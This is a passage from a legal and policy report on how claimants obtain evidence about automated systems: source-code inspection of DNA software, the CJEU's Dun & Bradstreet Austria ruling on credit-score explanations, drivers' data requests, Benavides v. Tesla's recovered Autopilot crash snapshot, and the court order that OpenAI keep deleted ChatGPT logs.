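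| She runs a working copy herself | How results change with the inputs, and whether known samples give sensible results | Rare conditions, and the reason for a strange result |
| She reads the code under supervision | Undocumented rules like the one in FST | Whether a suspicious line affects real results |
| She reads and runs the code, with test records and change logs | Both the rules and their effects | Errors in data she does not have |

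The terms of an order matter. Cybergenetics first offered to let Pickett's expert inspect the code under video surveillance. He could take only handwritten notes, which he would have to hand over, and he could not use the internet or run the code. Any breach would bring an automatic fine of $1 million. The company later dropped the demand for the notes but kept most of the other terms. Adams doubted that any expert would accept them.

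The defence proposed a stand-alone computer, supplied by Cybergenetics, on which the expert could run software and take screenshots of relevant lines. He would have to keep everything confidential and could have no interest in a competing product. These terms protect the company against the obvious ways of copying its code but still allow real tests. The court also wanted penalties serious enough to deter a breach. Criminal Legal News reports that the court mentioned suspending licences, disciplinary action and prosecution for criminal contempt.

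Vendors have a serious case for keeping even this kind of access rare. Perlin said at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that his patents do not disclose the code. A competitor who saw it could copy the parts that took longest to develop, perhaps without Cybergenetics noticing, and damages could not make the code secret again. The people best qualified to review the code may also work for a competitor later. If companies could not protect such work, fewer might invest in it, which would also hurt defendants. Cybergenetics says TrueAllele has contributed to ten exonerations.

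Even a small risk adds up over many cases. Cybergenetics says that crime laboratories have used TrueAllele in 10,000 criminal cases. If 1,000 defendants obtained an inspection, and each inspection independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Vendors can also argue that reading code is a slow way to find errors. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years.

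The calculation is a good argument against a new inspection in every case, but not against a thorough independent review of each version, with findings that later defendants could use. Reviewers don't have to read every line with equal care, because change logs and bug reports help them find the risky parts. A defence expert in *Chubbs* stated that other developers publish the code of comparable programs, although this doesn't prove that a company could stay in business that way.

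There is little evidence on how much supervised inspection harms software vendors. According to the New Jersey court's summary, Perlin warned in his declaration that competitors could profit from leaked code but gave no example of a leak under a protective order. The state's attorney general conceded that disclosure would not prejudice the prosecution, but that concession does not cover harm to Cybergenetics. STRmix's developers had to reveal its code in 2015, and San Diego's police laboratory was still using the program afterwards, so inspection did not drive it off the market. FST belonged to a city and had no sales to lose, so it cannot show whether inspection hurts sales.

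These few examples suggest that a commercial disaster is unlikely, but they can't rule out undetected copying. Courts could improve the evidence by requiring the inspection computer to log which files a reviewer opened and copied. If a competitor's product later contained similar code, both the vendor and the reviewer would have a record to rely on.

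## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: a right to one's own data against a trade secret

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check, and she spent more than five years trying to find out why. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much of it the person may see. US courts, by contrast, mostly let vendors keep their programs secret.

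### A good score and a refusal

The operator relied on a score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. The customer, identified only as CK in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the score. The company challenged the order, citing a trade secret. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and in October 2019 a federal court held that this explanation did not let her understand her score.

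CK now had a final decision in her favour, but the company sent her nothing more. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused because it thought the company had already disclosed enough. She then went to Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022). The company had told the authorities that its system rated her creditworthiness as particularly high, yet the operator had refused her a contract for €10 a month because of that system's rating. Given this contradiction, the court thought it highly probable that the company's account was false.

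"Equal weighting" would explain little even if it were true. Suppose, for illustration, that the company turns three facts into numbers and averages them:

score = (age value + sex value + address value) / 3

If she gets 80 for her age, 70 for her sex and 15 for her address, her score is 55, and she fails if the pass mark is 60. All three facts have the same weight, but her address is the main reason she fails. To see this, she has to know how the company turns each fact into a number.

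The Vienna court appointed a university professor as its expert, and he asked for the facts about CK that the company had used, the formula, the value it gave her for each fact, and the intervals within which different facts get the same value. To let her check the answers, the company would also have to list at least 100 other people it had scored with the same formula, mostly within six months of her score, and say who had received those scores. It would have to document all 100 cases, or at least 25 that the court picked.

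The other cases are necessary because a single score can't confirm a formula. The company could write any number of formulas that happen to produce 55. Suppose it presents a false one that agrees with the real one in 90% of cases. The chance that it reproduces 25 randomly chosen scores is

0.9²⁵ ≈ 7%

With 100 scores, the chance falls to about 0.003%. Knowing who received each score would also make it harder for the company to alter the comparison cases, because the recipients may have their own copies.

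### Which company has to answer

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 15 lets people ask any organisation whether it is processing data about them and get a copy of that data. The first copy is free, and the organisation normally has one month to reply. They don't need a lawyer or a pending lawsuit. For automated decisions, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them.

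Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can have a human intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU linked the two articles in CK's case. It held that the main purpose of the information about the logic is to let people use these rights, since nobody can properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

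In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had disclosed the score and an outline of its method but kept the weights secret. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Before the ruling, a credit agency could answer that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision, although lenders usually don't know how agencies calculate the scores.

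This ruling lets a claimant go directly to the vendor that produced the score, which Mobley could not do with Workday without suing. But she may have to show how heavily the deployer relied on the score, and the deployer holds those figures. A human step can also take the decision outside Article 22. The District Court of The Hague rejected a request from a customer of the bank Bunq because, after the bank's algorithm flagged a suspicious payment, its employees had carried out every later step, including blocking his accounts. A company that argues, as UnitedHealth does, that people made every decision could therefore try to avoid explaining its software at all.

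### What the company has to explain

According to the Court of Justice of the EU, the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to produce the result. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-203/22* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The company must do this even if the system is complex. A general description of the method isn't enough, because the explanation has to match what the company did. If the profile that led to the refusal differs from the good score the company reported to her, she can get that profile and an explanation of the difference.

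The Court also held that a company cannot satisfy the duty merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is short and clear enough for an ordinary customer. This protects people from explanations they can't understand, but it also means that CK can't insist on the formula simply because her expert would find it more useful than a summary.

| What the Vienna expert wanted | How the Court's ruling applies |
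|---|---|
| The facts about CK that the company used | She has a right to this data and can check that it is correct |
| The formula | It is not a sufficient explanation, and the company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm |
| The value for each fact, and the intervals | She must be able to understand how the company used her data; showing how changed data would have changed the result may be enough |
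| At least 100 other people's scores | If the answer requires other people's data, a court or authority decides what she may see |

The suggestion about changed data would work well in the example above. If another address had given her 40 instead of 15, her score would have been about 63 and she would have passed. Telling her this would show that her address mattered without revealing the formula. But she would also have passed, with a score of about 62, if her age value had been 100 instead of 80. A company that preferred not to discuss addresses could truthfully tell her only that she would have passed at a different age. A useful answer would go through every fact in turn and say whether changing it would have changed the result.

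CK would still have to trust that the company's explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let her check its accuracy. The Court of Justice answered that she can check her personal data and that the explanation must describe what really happened, but it did not require the comparison cases that the expert considered necessary for checking the explanation. This is a serious gap in a dispute that began with an apparently false account. Under Stewart's distinction between explanation and verification, the ruling clearly secures only explanation.

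Even the personal data can be hard to interpret. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, imagines a lender that tracks which websites applicants visit. One applicant's file shows 50 visits to a newspaper's site in a day, and the lender deletes the figure as a probable browser fault before scoring her. If the lender sends her only the data it collected, she may wrongly blame the 50 visits for her refusal. She needs to see the inputs the model received and any corrections the lender made.

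### Who weighs the trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because the interests have to be weighed in each case. A company that believes its answer would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the competent authority or court, which can allow full or partial disclosure. Wherever possible, the person should be informed in a way that does not infringe anyone else's rights. The result should not be a refusal to provide any information.

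This improves claimants' position because the person who decides whether the secret deserves protection can read it instead of relying on the vendor's description. The authority's staff are bound to secrecy, and complaining to the authority is normally free.

The Court did not say how much weight a trade secret has against a €10 phone contract, or whether a mortgage would count for more. CK would also have to argue about documents she may never have seen. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets judges restrict confidential documents to a small group, but the group must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The Court did not extend this guarantee to access requests, so the authority or judge may have to find the faults in a scoring formula alone, or pay an expert to do it.

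The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so it left the Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must send CK. The ruling also affects other lenders and credit agencies. Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to make companies aware of the right.

### What a claimant can prove with her own file

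An access request can give a claimant the facts that are hardest to get before a lawsuit: whether an automated system was involved, what it recorded about her, and which facts counted against her. If the record contains a false debt or somebody else's bankruptcy, she can demand a correction and may not need to sue. She also gets a written statement that the company will find hard to retract.

Her own file can sometimes prove discrimination too. The finance company Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit using a scoring system that gave men fewer points than women, and native Finnish speakers fewer than native Swedish speakers. Finland's discrimination tribunal found that this was direct discrimination, which means treating somebody worse because of a protected characteristic. The points showed the difference, so nobody had to compare refusal rates.

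The details that the Vienna expert wanted would be especially useful for proving discrimination. If CK learned that she got 70 for being a woman and that a man would have got 85, she would have strong evidence of direct discrimination without seeing any man's file. A summary that lists "sex, age and address" as factors would not show her whether each one raised or lowered her score.

Indirect discrimination is much harder to prove this way because she gets only her own data. She would struggle to show, for instance, that a low value for certain addresses mostly hurts an ethnic minority. Even the expert's 100 comparison cases would probably not be enough, since he wanted them for checking the formula, not for comparing groups.

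Grozdanovski (2025) examined this problem for AI in recruitment and found that neither the GDPR nor the EU AI Act's separate right to an explanation guarantees automatic disclosure. Both set conditions that a rejected applicant may not know enough to meet.

She may also run out of time. In Germany, an applicant generally has two months after a rejection to claim compensation for discrimination. A company has one month to answer an access request and can take two more if the request is complex, so the answer may arrive too late. She should make her claim before the deadline even if she is still waiting for the data.

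The right of access doesn't oblige a company to keep any data, and the GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. The comparison scores closest to CK's own were nearly five years old or older when the Court ruled. A company could lawfully have deleted many of them by then unless another rule or the dispute itself required it to keep them.

### Drivers and a patient who wanted evidence

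Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used access requests to find out how the apps gave them work, set their pay and penalised them. A drivers' union supported the drivers, as did Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers get their data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour.

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. It said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. The decisions therefore fell under Article 22, and Uber had to explain them. In the case against Ola, the court ordered the company to disclose information about the profiles it used, including scores for how likely a driver was to commit fraud. The Amsterdam courts looked at what the reviewers had done, whereas the bank customer in The Hague lost because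 employees had been involved.

The companies also argued that the drivers were abusing their right because they wanted the data for other purposes, such as negotiating over working conditions or preparing lawsuits. The court rejected this argument because people do not have to give a reason for an access request, and having a further purpose doesn't make the request abusive.

The drivers won, but in October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not given two of them a proper explanation, and the daily penalties had added up to €584,000. A similar penalty could have sped up CK's case. The Vienna court noted that the city should have set one from the start, payable for each day Dun and Bradstreet failed to comply.

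Drivers can also combine the data they each receive. Pasquale describes how unions, journalists and campaign groups use access requests to expose questionable practices. If 200 drivers share their trip records, a union can compare what the app paid them for similar journeys, which no driver could do alone. But the contributors are rarely a fair sample. If Uber closed all their accounts, the combined files can't show what share of drivers lost their accounts, or whether one group lost them more often than another.

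The Court of Justice dealt more directly with evidence for a lawsuit in *FT (Copies of medical records)* (C-307/22), a case about a dentist in Germany. A patient suspected mistakes in the treatment and asked for the medical records to make a claim. The dentist wanted the patient to pay for the copy, as German law allowed. In October 2023, the Court held that the first copy is free even if the patient wants it for a purpose unrelated to data protection. The patient could also get complete copies of documents if these were needed to understand the data and check that the data were accurate and complete.

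### The dispute over requests made for litigation

In March 2026, the Court limited this right. A man living in Austria had signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, an optician in Germany, and asked for his data thirteen days later. According to Agence Europe, the company refused because he was known for subscribing to newsletters, requesting his data and then seeking compensation when companies turned him down. Under the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a company may refuse a request made solely to claim compensation later for an alleged GDPR breach.

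This can apply even to a first request, but the company has to prove that the person acted with abusive intent, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU* describes as a high burden. The Austrian firm E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages* adds that breaching the right of access can itself support a claim for damages, so refusing without good grounds is risky.

This ruling poses little risk to most people harmed by an automated decision. The man at the optician's had allegedly created his own grievance, whereas CK had already been refused a phone contract when she asked for her data. She wanted to understand and contest that decision, and the right to information about the logic behind a decision exists for that purpose.

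The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law, could weaken the position of such people. The European Commission presented it on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Companies can already refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests or charge a fee for them. The proposal would let them do the same when people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", the legal news site Mondaq reports. Companies would still have to justify a refusal, but under an accompanying recital, which guides how courts read the law, they would have to show the abuse only to a "reasonable level".

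The amendment's effect depends largely on what counts as "abuse". If a company has to show real misconduct, the amendment mostly confirms the optician ruling, though with a lower standard of proof. The Commission's examples suggest this reading. They include people who provoke a refusal to demand compensation, and people who offer to drop a request in return for a benefit. But if any purpose other than data protection counts as abuse, a company could refuse requests from the dentist's patient and the Uber drivers, and perhaps from anyone who mentions a lawsuit.

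Companies have understandable reasons to want a clearer limit. A broad request from a former employee can require a company to search years of emails and remove other people's data, and the employee may care more about a better settlement than about the emails. Pasquale reports that businesses fear expensive duties to document and explain their decisions. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus has since moved in the wrong direction because the member states have backed away from simplifying the GDPR.

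Digital rights groups and trade unions see more danger in the package. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, calls for rejecting it entirely in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A European Trade Union Institute study, reported in Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), concludes that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. The Commission had also wanted to rewrite Article 22, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change.

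The member states agreed on their common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They now have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until the new law applies, companies have to follow the current GDPR and the Court's rulings.

The optician ruling already lets companies refuse the most blatant schemes, so the case for a broader exception is weak. A vague exception with a lower standard of proof would let a company that expects to be sued be the first to judge the claimant's motives. Even if an authority later overruled the company, the claimant could by then have missed the deadline for her claim. Claimants would also have a reason to hide their plans, and a company that doesn't know a lawsuit is coming may go on deleting the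 records they need. Lawmakers could instead name the conduct they want to stop and state that seeking evidence about a real decision is not abuse.

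## Benavides v. Tesla: crash data said to be missing

In April 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot system on hit a parked car in Florida, killing a young woman and severely injuring her boyfriend. The car sent Tesla a detailed record of the crash almost immediately. When the victims' side requested the record in a lawsuit four years later, Tesla answered that it had never arrived. In October 2024 experts for the victims' side recovered a copy from the wrecked car's computer, along with evidence that Tesla had received the original. In August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the company has appealed.

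### From the crash to the recovered data

Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver has to keep watching the road. George McGee was using it in his 2019 Model S in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and looked away to find it. The car passed a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

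After a collision, a Tesla's computer normally compiles a package of data called a snapshot and sends it to the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla's system should then index the snapshot under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer and distribute the files across its servers, where they also get an ID for the trip. Tesla can use the files to make an augmented video showing what the car's systems detected and how they responded.

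The upload worked that night. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post article by Thadani and Siddiqui based partly on court records, reports that Tesla's servers sent the car an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. A file marked this way usually stays in memory until the computer overwrites it, so a copy can survive for years in a computer that nobody switches on.

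About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the meeting. A technician copied data from the computer behind the central screen and told Riso the data were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the Autopilot computer had transmitted data during the visit. An engineer who testified for the plaintiffs said that switching that computer on could have started a software update and put the snapshot at risk.

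Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued the following year. From May 2023 they asked for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla produced video from the front camera and some logs. It said it had searched for the snapshot under both IDs, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent it. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any augmented video that existed, but the two sides could not agree on the wording of a written order.

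The plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol in August 2024. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' specialist, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that this could easily destroy evidence. After long negotiations, the two sides agreed on terms for him to extract the data. He worked from a forensic copy, a duplicate of the memory that can be searched without running the original computer, and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation from Tesla. After a joint inspection that October, Tesla had extracted more logs but no snapshot. It later admitted having had the snapshot all along.

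### Mistake or cover-up

| Event | What is established | What the plaintiffs allege | What Tesla says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police visit, 2019 | The Autopilot computer transmitted data, contrary to the technician's testimony | Tesla persuaded the police not to ask for the snapshot | It did nothing improper |
| Search of the servers, 2023–24 | Tesla had the snapshot but did not produce it | Somebody had tried to delete it from the servers on purpose | A diligent search under the usual IDs found nothing |
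| Examination of the computers, 2024 | The plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole snapshot | Tesla tried to delete or overwrite it | Recovery took unconventional methods that it had no reason to try |

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat it as proven that Autopilot was defective. She refused both requests in April 2025. She found too little evidence that Tesla had willfully withheld the snapshot or tried to destroy it, and called its failure to find the data negligent. The plaintiffs also had three months left before trial to use the snapshot, so the delay had not damaged their case. Bloom ordered Tesla to pay the fees and costs the plaintiffs had incurred because of the search for the data.

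The trial that summer did not establish what had happened on the servers. According to Law360, Tesla software manager David Shoemaker testified that somebody had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but he didn't know how or why. Tesla maintained that nobody had deleted the relevant data. Both statements could be roughly true if somebody removed the index entry but left the files in place, which would also explain why a search by ID failed. A log of changes to the index could have shown who removed the entry and when, though not necessarily why. The jury ruled on the car's design, the warnings and the damages, so its verdict does not settle whether Tesla hid anything.

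Reimbursing the other side's costs gives a company little reason to search carefully. Suppose, with invented figures, that missing data would save it $10 million in damages, and that it would have to pay $1 million in costs if the other side found the data. Let p be the chance that they find it. On these figures alone, the company gains from a careless search as long as

(1 − p) × 10 > p × 1

which holds unless p is above about 91%. The calculation leaves out how jurors react when they learn about the search, and in this case that may have mattered far more than the costs.

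### What the snapshot added to the case

In the augmented video that greentheonly made from the snapshot, the system detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet. It plans a path straight through the parked Tahoe. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the jury that Autopilot had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, used the same video to argue that McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching. He called the snapshot "an amazingly helpful piece of information".

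At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so the two detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before the car would have reached those points. The distance it needs to stop is

stopping distance = v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a its deceleration. Hard braking on a dry road might slow it by about 26 feet per second every second, which gives a distance of about 160 feet. If the car had braked fully at the first detection, it would have stopped just in time. If it had waited until it detected the pedestrian, it would have covered the 116 feet and still been going at over 30 mph. A driver who took one second to react to the first detection would also have hit the Tahoe, although McGee could have seen the stop sign and the flashing red light before that.

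The plaintiffs also relied on radar logs covering the two minutes before the crash, which they said would prove that the radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, almost four seconds before impact. That would have left room to stop. But detecting the Tahoe that early would not prove that the software could reliably distinguish a parked car beyond the end of the road from a harmless object beside it. Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 could have braked for such an obstacle.

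Much of the case against Tesla did not depend on the snapshot. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the system did too little to make sure drivers paid attention. McGee's account and the location of the crash did much to establish the facts behind both arguments. Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, also admitted promotional videos and public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, because they could show what an ordinary buyer would expect of Autopilot. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, sees marketing that overpromises as a source of punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant.

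The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). It put the compensatory damages at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owes

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because Tesla had covered up data, and Tesla (2025) quoted her in its motion for a new trial. According to the motion, Bloom had ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but had let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Cummings was not in the jury room, and Tesla had a reason to blame the verdict on evidence it wanted excluded. The jurors may have been angry about the missing snapshot, Musk's promises, or both, and the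 verdict doesn't show which.

### The appeal

Before the trial, Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reports. Bloom rejected Tesla's challenge to the verdict in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she found that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, still listed the case as pending in August.

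Business groups and three states filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Under that limit, Tesla would owe about $170 million in total.

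It matters more to future claimants whether jurors may hear how a company handled its data after an accident. Tesla argued in its motion that this evidence is irrelevant to whether a car is defective. The argument is reasonable, since a badly run archive doesn't affect a car's brakes. But if courts exclude such evidence and find no intent to hide the data, a company that finds a crucial record late may have to do little more than pay the other side's costs.

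### What happens when electronic evidence is really lost

In the United States, a party has to preserve relevant evidence once a lawsuit has begun or is reasonably foreseeable. Tesla had good reason to expect one by mid-2019, when its lawyer was arranging the police visit after a fatal crash. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed what a federal court can do if a party loses electronic information. The judge asks:

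1. Should the party have preserved the information for the lawsuit?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore or replace the information through further discovery?

If all three answers are yes and the loss has harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it (an adverse inference) only after finding that this party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of it. A judge who finds this intent can also dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party that lost the data.

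This requirement replaced a looser one, a "culpable state of mind", which an influential appeals court had held could include negligence (Allman, 2020). The change has made severe penalties harder to get. In another case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2021) noted that judges in the region disagreed about whether they could still punish the loss of electronic data under older tests.

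Requiring intent makes sense because someone who destroys a file on purpose probably expected it to hurt their case, which is evidence about its contents that a random loss doesn't provide. If Tesla is right that the snapshot helped its defence, inferring that it was unfavourable would have been wrong. The drawback is that the claimant suffers for the other side's carelessness. Some other rules favour claimants more, such as the US guidelines that let agencies infer an adverse impact from missing hiring records and the EU's presumptions that a product was defective.

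Rule 37(e) did not apply to the snapshot because the plaintiffs' experts had restored it. Bloom instead applied the part of Rule 37 that covers disobeying discovery orders. If the experts had failed, the plaintiffs would also have lacked the confirmation message, their best proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Even after seeing this proof, Bloom was not convinced that Tesla had acted intentionally, so without it the plaintiffs would probably not have got an adverse inference.

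A Florida state judge did find intent in a separate lawsuit against Tesla. The dispute was over test incident reports, which Tesla's own testing protocols required, according to Electrek. Tesla's lawyers wrote in June 2025 that the company had not located any. The next month Tesla produced 123,000 pages of these reports and other testing documents, according to CleanTechnica (2025). In October the judge called the earlier claim "not credible" and ruled that Tesla had willfully disregarded his court's orders. A written requirement to create a record makes it harder for a company to say later that none exists.

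### Recorders that the law prescribes

The duty to preserve covers only what a company has chosen to record. Rules on vehicle recorders specify in advance what the recorders must store. In the United States, Part 563 of the federal vehicle safety regulations sets standards for event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a crash. The rule doesn't require cars to have these recorders, but nearly all new cars do. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems that let the driver stop watching the road in certain conditions, and it requires a data storage system for automated driving.

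| | US event data recorder | UN data storage system | Tesla's snapshot in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Speed, accelerator, brakes, seat belts and the force of the impact | When the system goes on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision | What the car's systems detected, processed and commanded before the crash |
| How long the data last | Locked in memory if an airbag deploys; newer events can replace those from lesser crashes | Until newer entries replace the oldest; the regulation recommends room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use | In the car, until something overwrites the deleted file; at Tesla, for as long as the company keeps it, subject to any duty to preserve it |
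| Who can read them | The car's owner, or others with the owner's consent, a court order or another legal exception, using a tool that must be commercially available | Whoever national law allows, through a standard interface | Tesla, or a specialist with access to the car's computer |

An event data recorder would mainly have helped Tesla. The US rule has required these recorders to store speed, accelerator and brake data for the five seconds before a crash, which would have covered about the last 450 feet McGee drove. Tesla says he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and the recorder could confirm this. A change adopted in December 2024 extends the period to 20 seconds, or about 1,800 feet at his speed, once manufacturers have to comply. Even with this change, the rule does not require a car to record whether a system like Autopilot was on or what its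 cameras detected.

The UN regulation would not have covered Autopilot, which required an attentive driver, and the United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of falsely telling the court that Autopilot was not engaged before the accident. A log like the one in the regulation could still have settled that dispute quickly, because it would have recorded each time the system went on or off. It would not have recorded when the system detected the Tahoe. The regulation also allows recorded times to be off by a second, and McGee's car travelled 91 feet in that time.

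Neither rule would have produced the snapshot. If the US requirement for a commercially available tool had covered snapshots, Riso could have copied the data in 2019 without relying on Tesla's technician. A simpler rule could have required Tesla to give the police a copy of the automatic confirmation. If investigators had held a dated receipt with the snapshot's ID, Tesla could hardly have concluded in 2023 that the car had sent nothing.

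Wider access creates privacy and security risks. Snapshots can contain images of bystanders, and an interface that the police can use might also give thieves a way into the car's computer. Tesla is tightening its controls on crash data, and greentheonly says he could not extract the data if a similar accident happened today. Stronger protection against intruders can leave only the manufacturer able to read the record.

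Someone also has to preserve the car. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to keep a wrecked car until they know what happened, because insurers often write such cars off. Angulo and the Benavides Leon family could not make that request, since the car belonged to McGee. They got the snapshot because the Highway Patrol still had the computers more than five years after the crash.

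## The order to keep ChatGPT logs: preserving evidence against users' privacy

For four and a half months in 2025, a US court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that its users had deleted. The order came in *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*, a copyright lawsuit. Although the case does not concern decisions about people, it is the most extensive court dispute so far over keeping AI logs. People who sue over discrimination face the same conflict between preserving evidence and protecting privacy, because they often need records about people who are not part of the lawsuit.

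### Deleted conversations as evidence

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They say OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces some of those articles in its answers. OpenAI calls the training fair use, a kind of copying that US law allows without permission. The logs matter to both sides because they show what people used ChatGPT for and how often it reproduced an article.

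In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI stop deleting logs. She refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether the company could set aside the conversations that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws. By May it still had not said whether it would keep this data without a court order. On 13 May Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a privacy law might require deletion.

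In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) protested that it would have to disregard its commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and institutions. It also argued that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones could add little. That is true only if deleted conversations resemble the rest. When Wang refused to reconsider on 16 May, she repeated her January example of someone who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything.

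Suppose that users delete a tenth of their conversations, and that copied articles turn up ten times as often in those as in the others. If the kept conversations contain one copy per million, the rate for all conversations is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per million

and the kept logs show only about half the problem. But the publishers had not shown that users behave this way, and OpenAI's objection of 3 June complained that the court had no evidence to justify so sweeping an order. Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the litigation, rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they might be infringing copyright.

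Keeping only a random 1% of deleted conversations might have answered the question with less intrusion on users' privacy. Out of a billion conversations, ten million would have remained, which is plenty for estimating a rate. Someone who had deleted 50 conversations would have had about a 40% chance that at least one survived. Keeping every deleted conversation from 1% of users would have spared the other 99% completely, but a person's whole history is much easier to trace to them than a single conversation. The court later had OpenAI compare samples to see what the deletions had removed, but the results are redacted in the public version of the publishers' brief.

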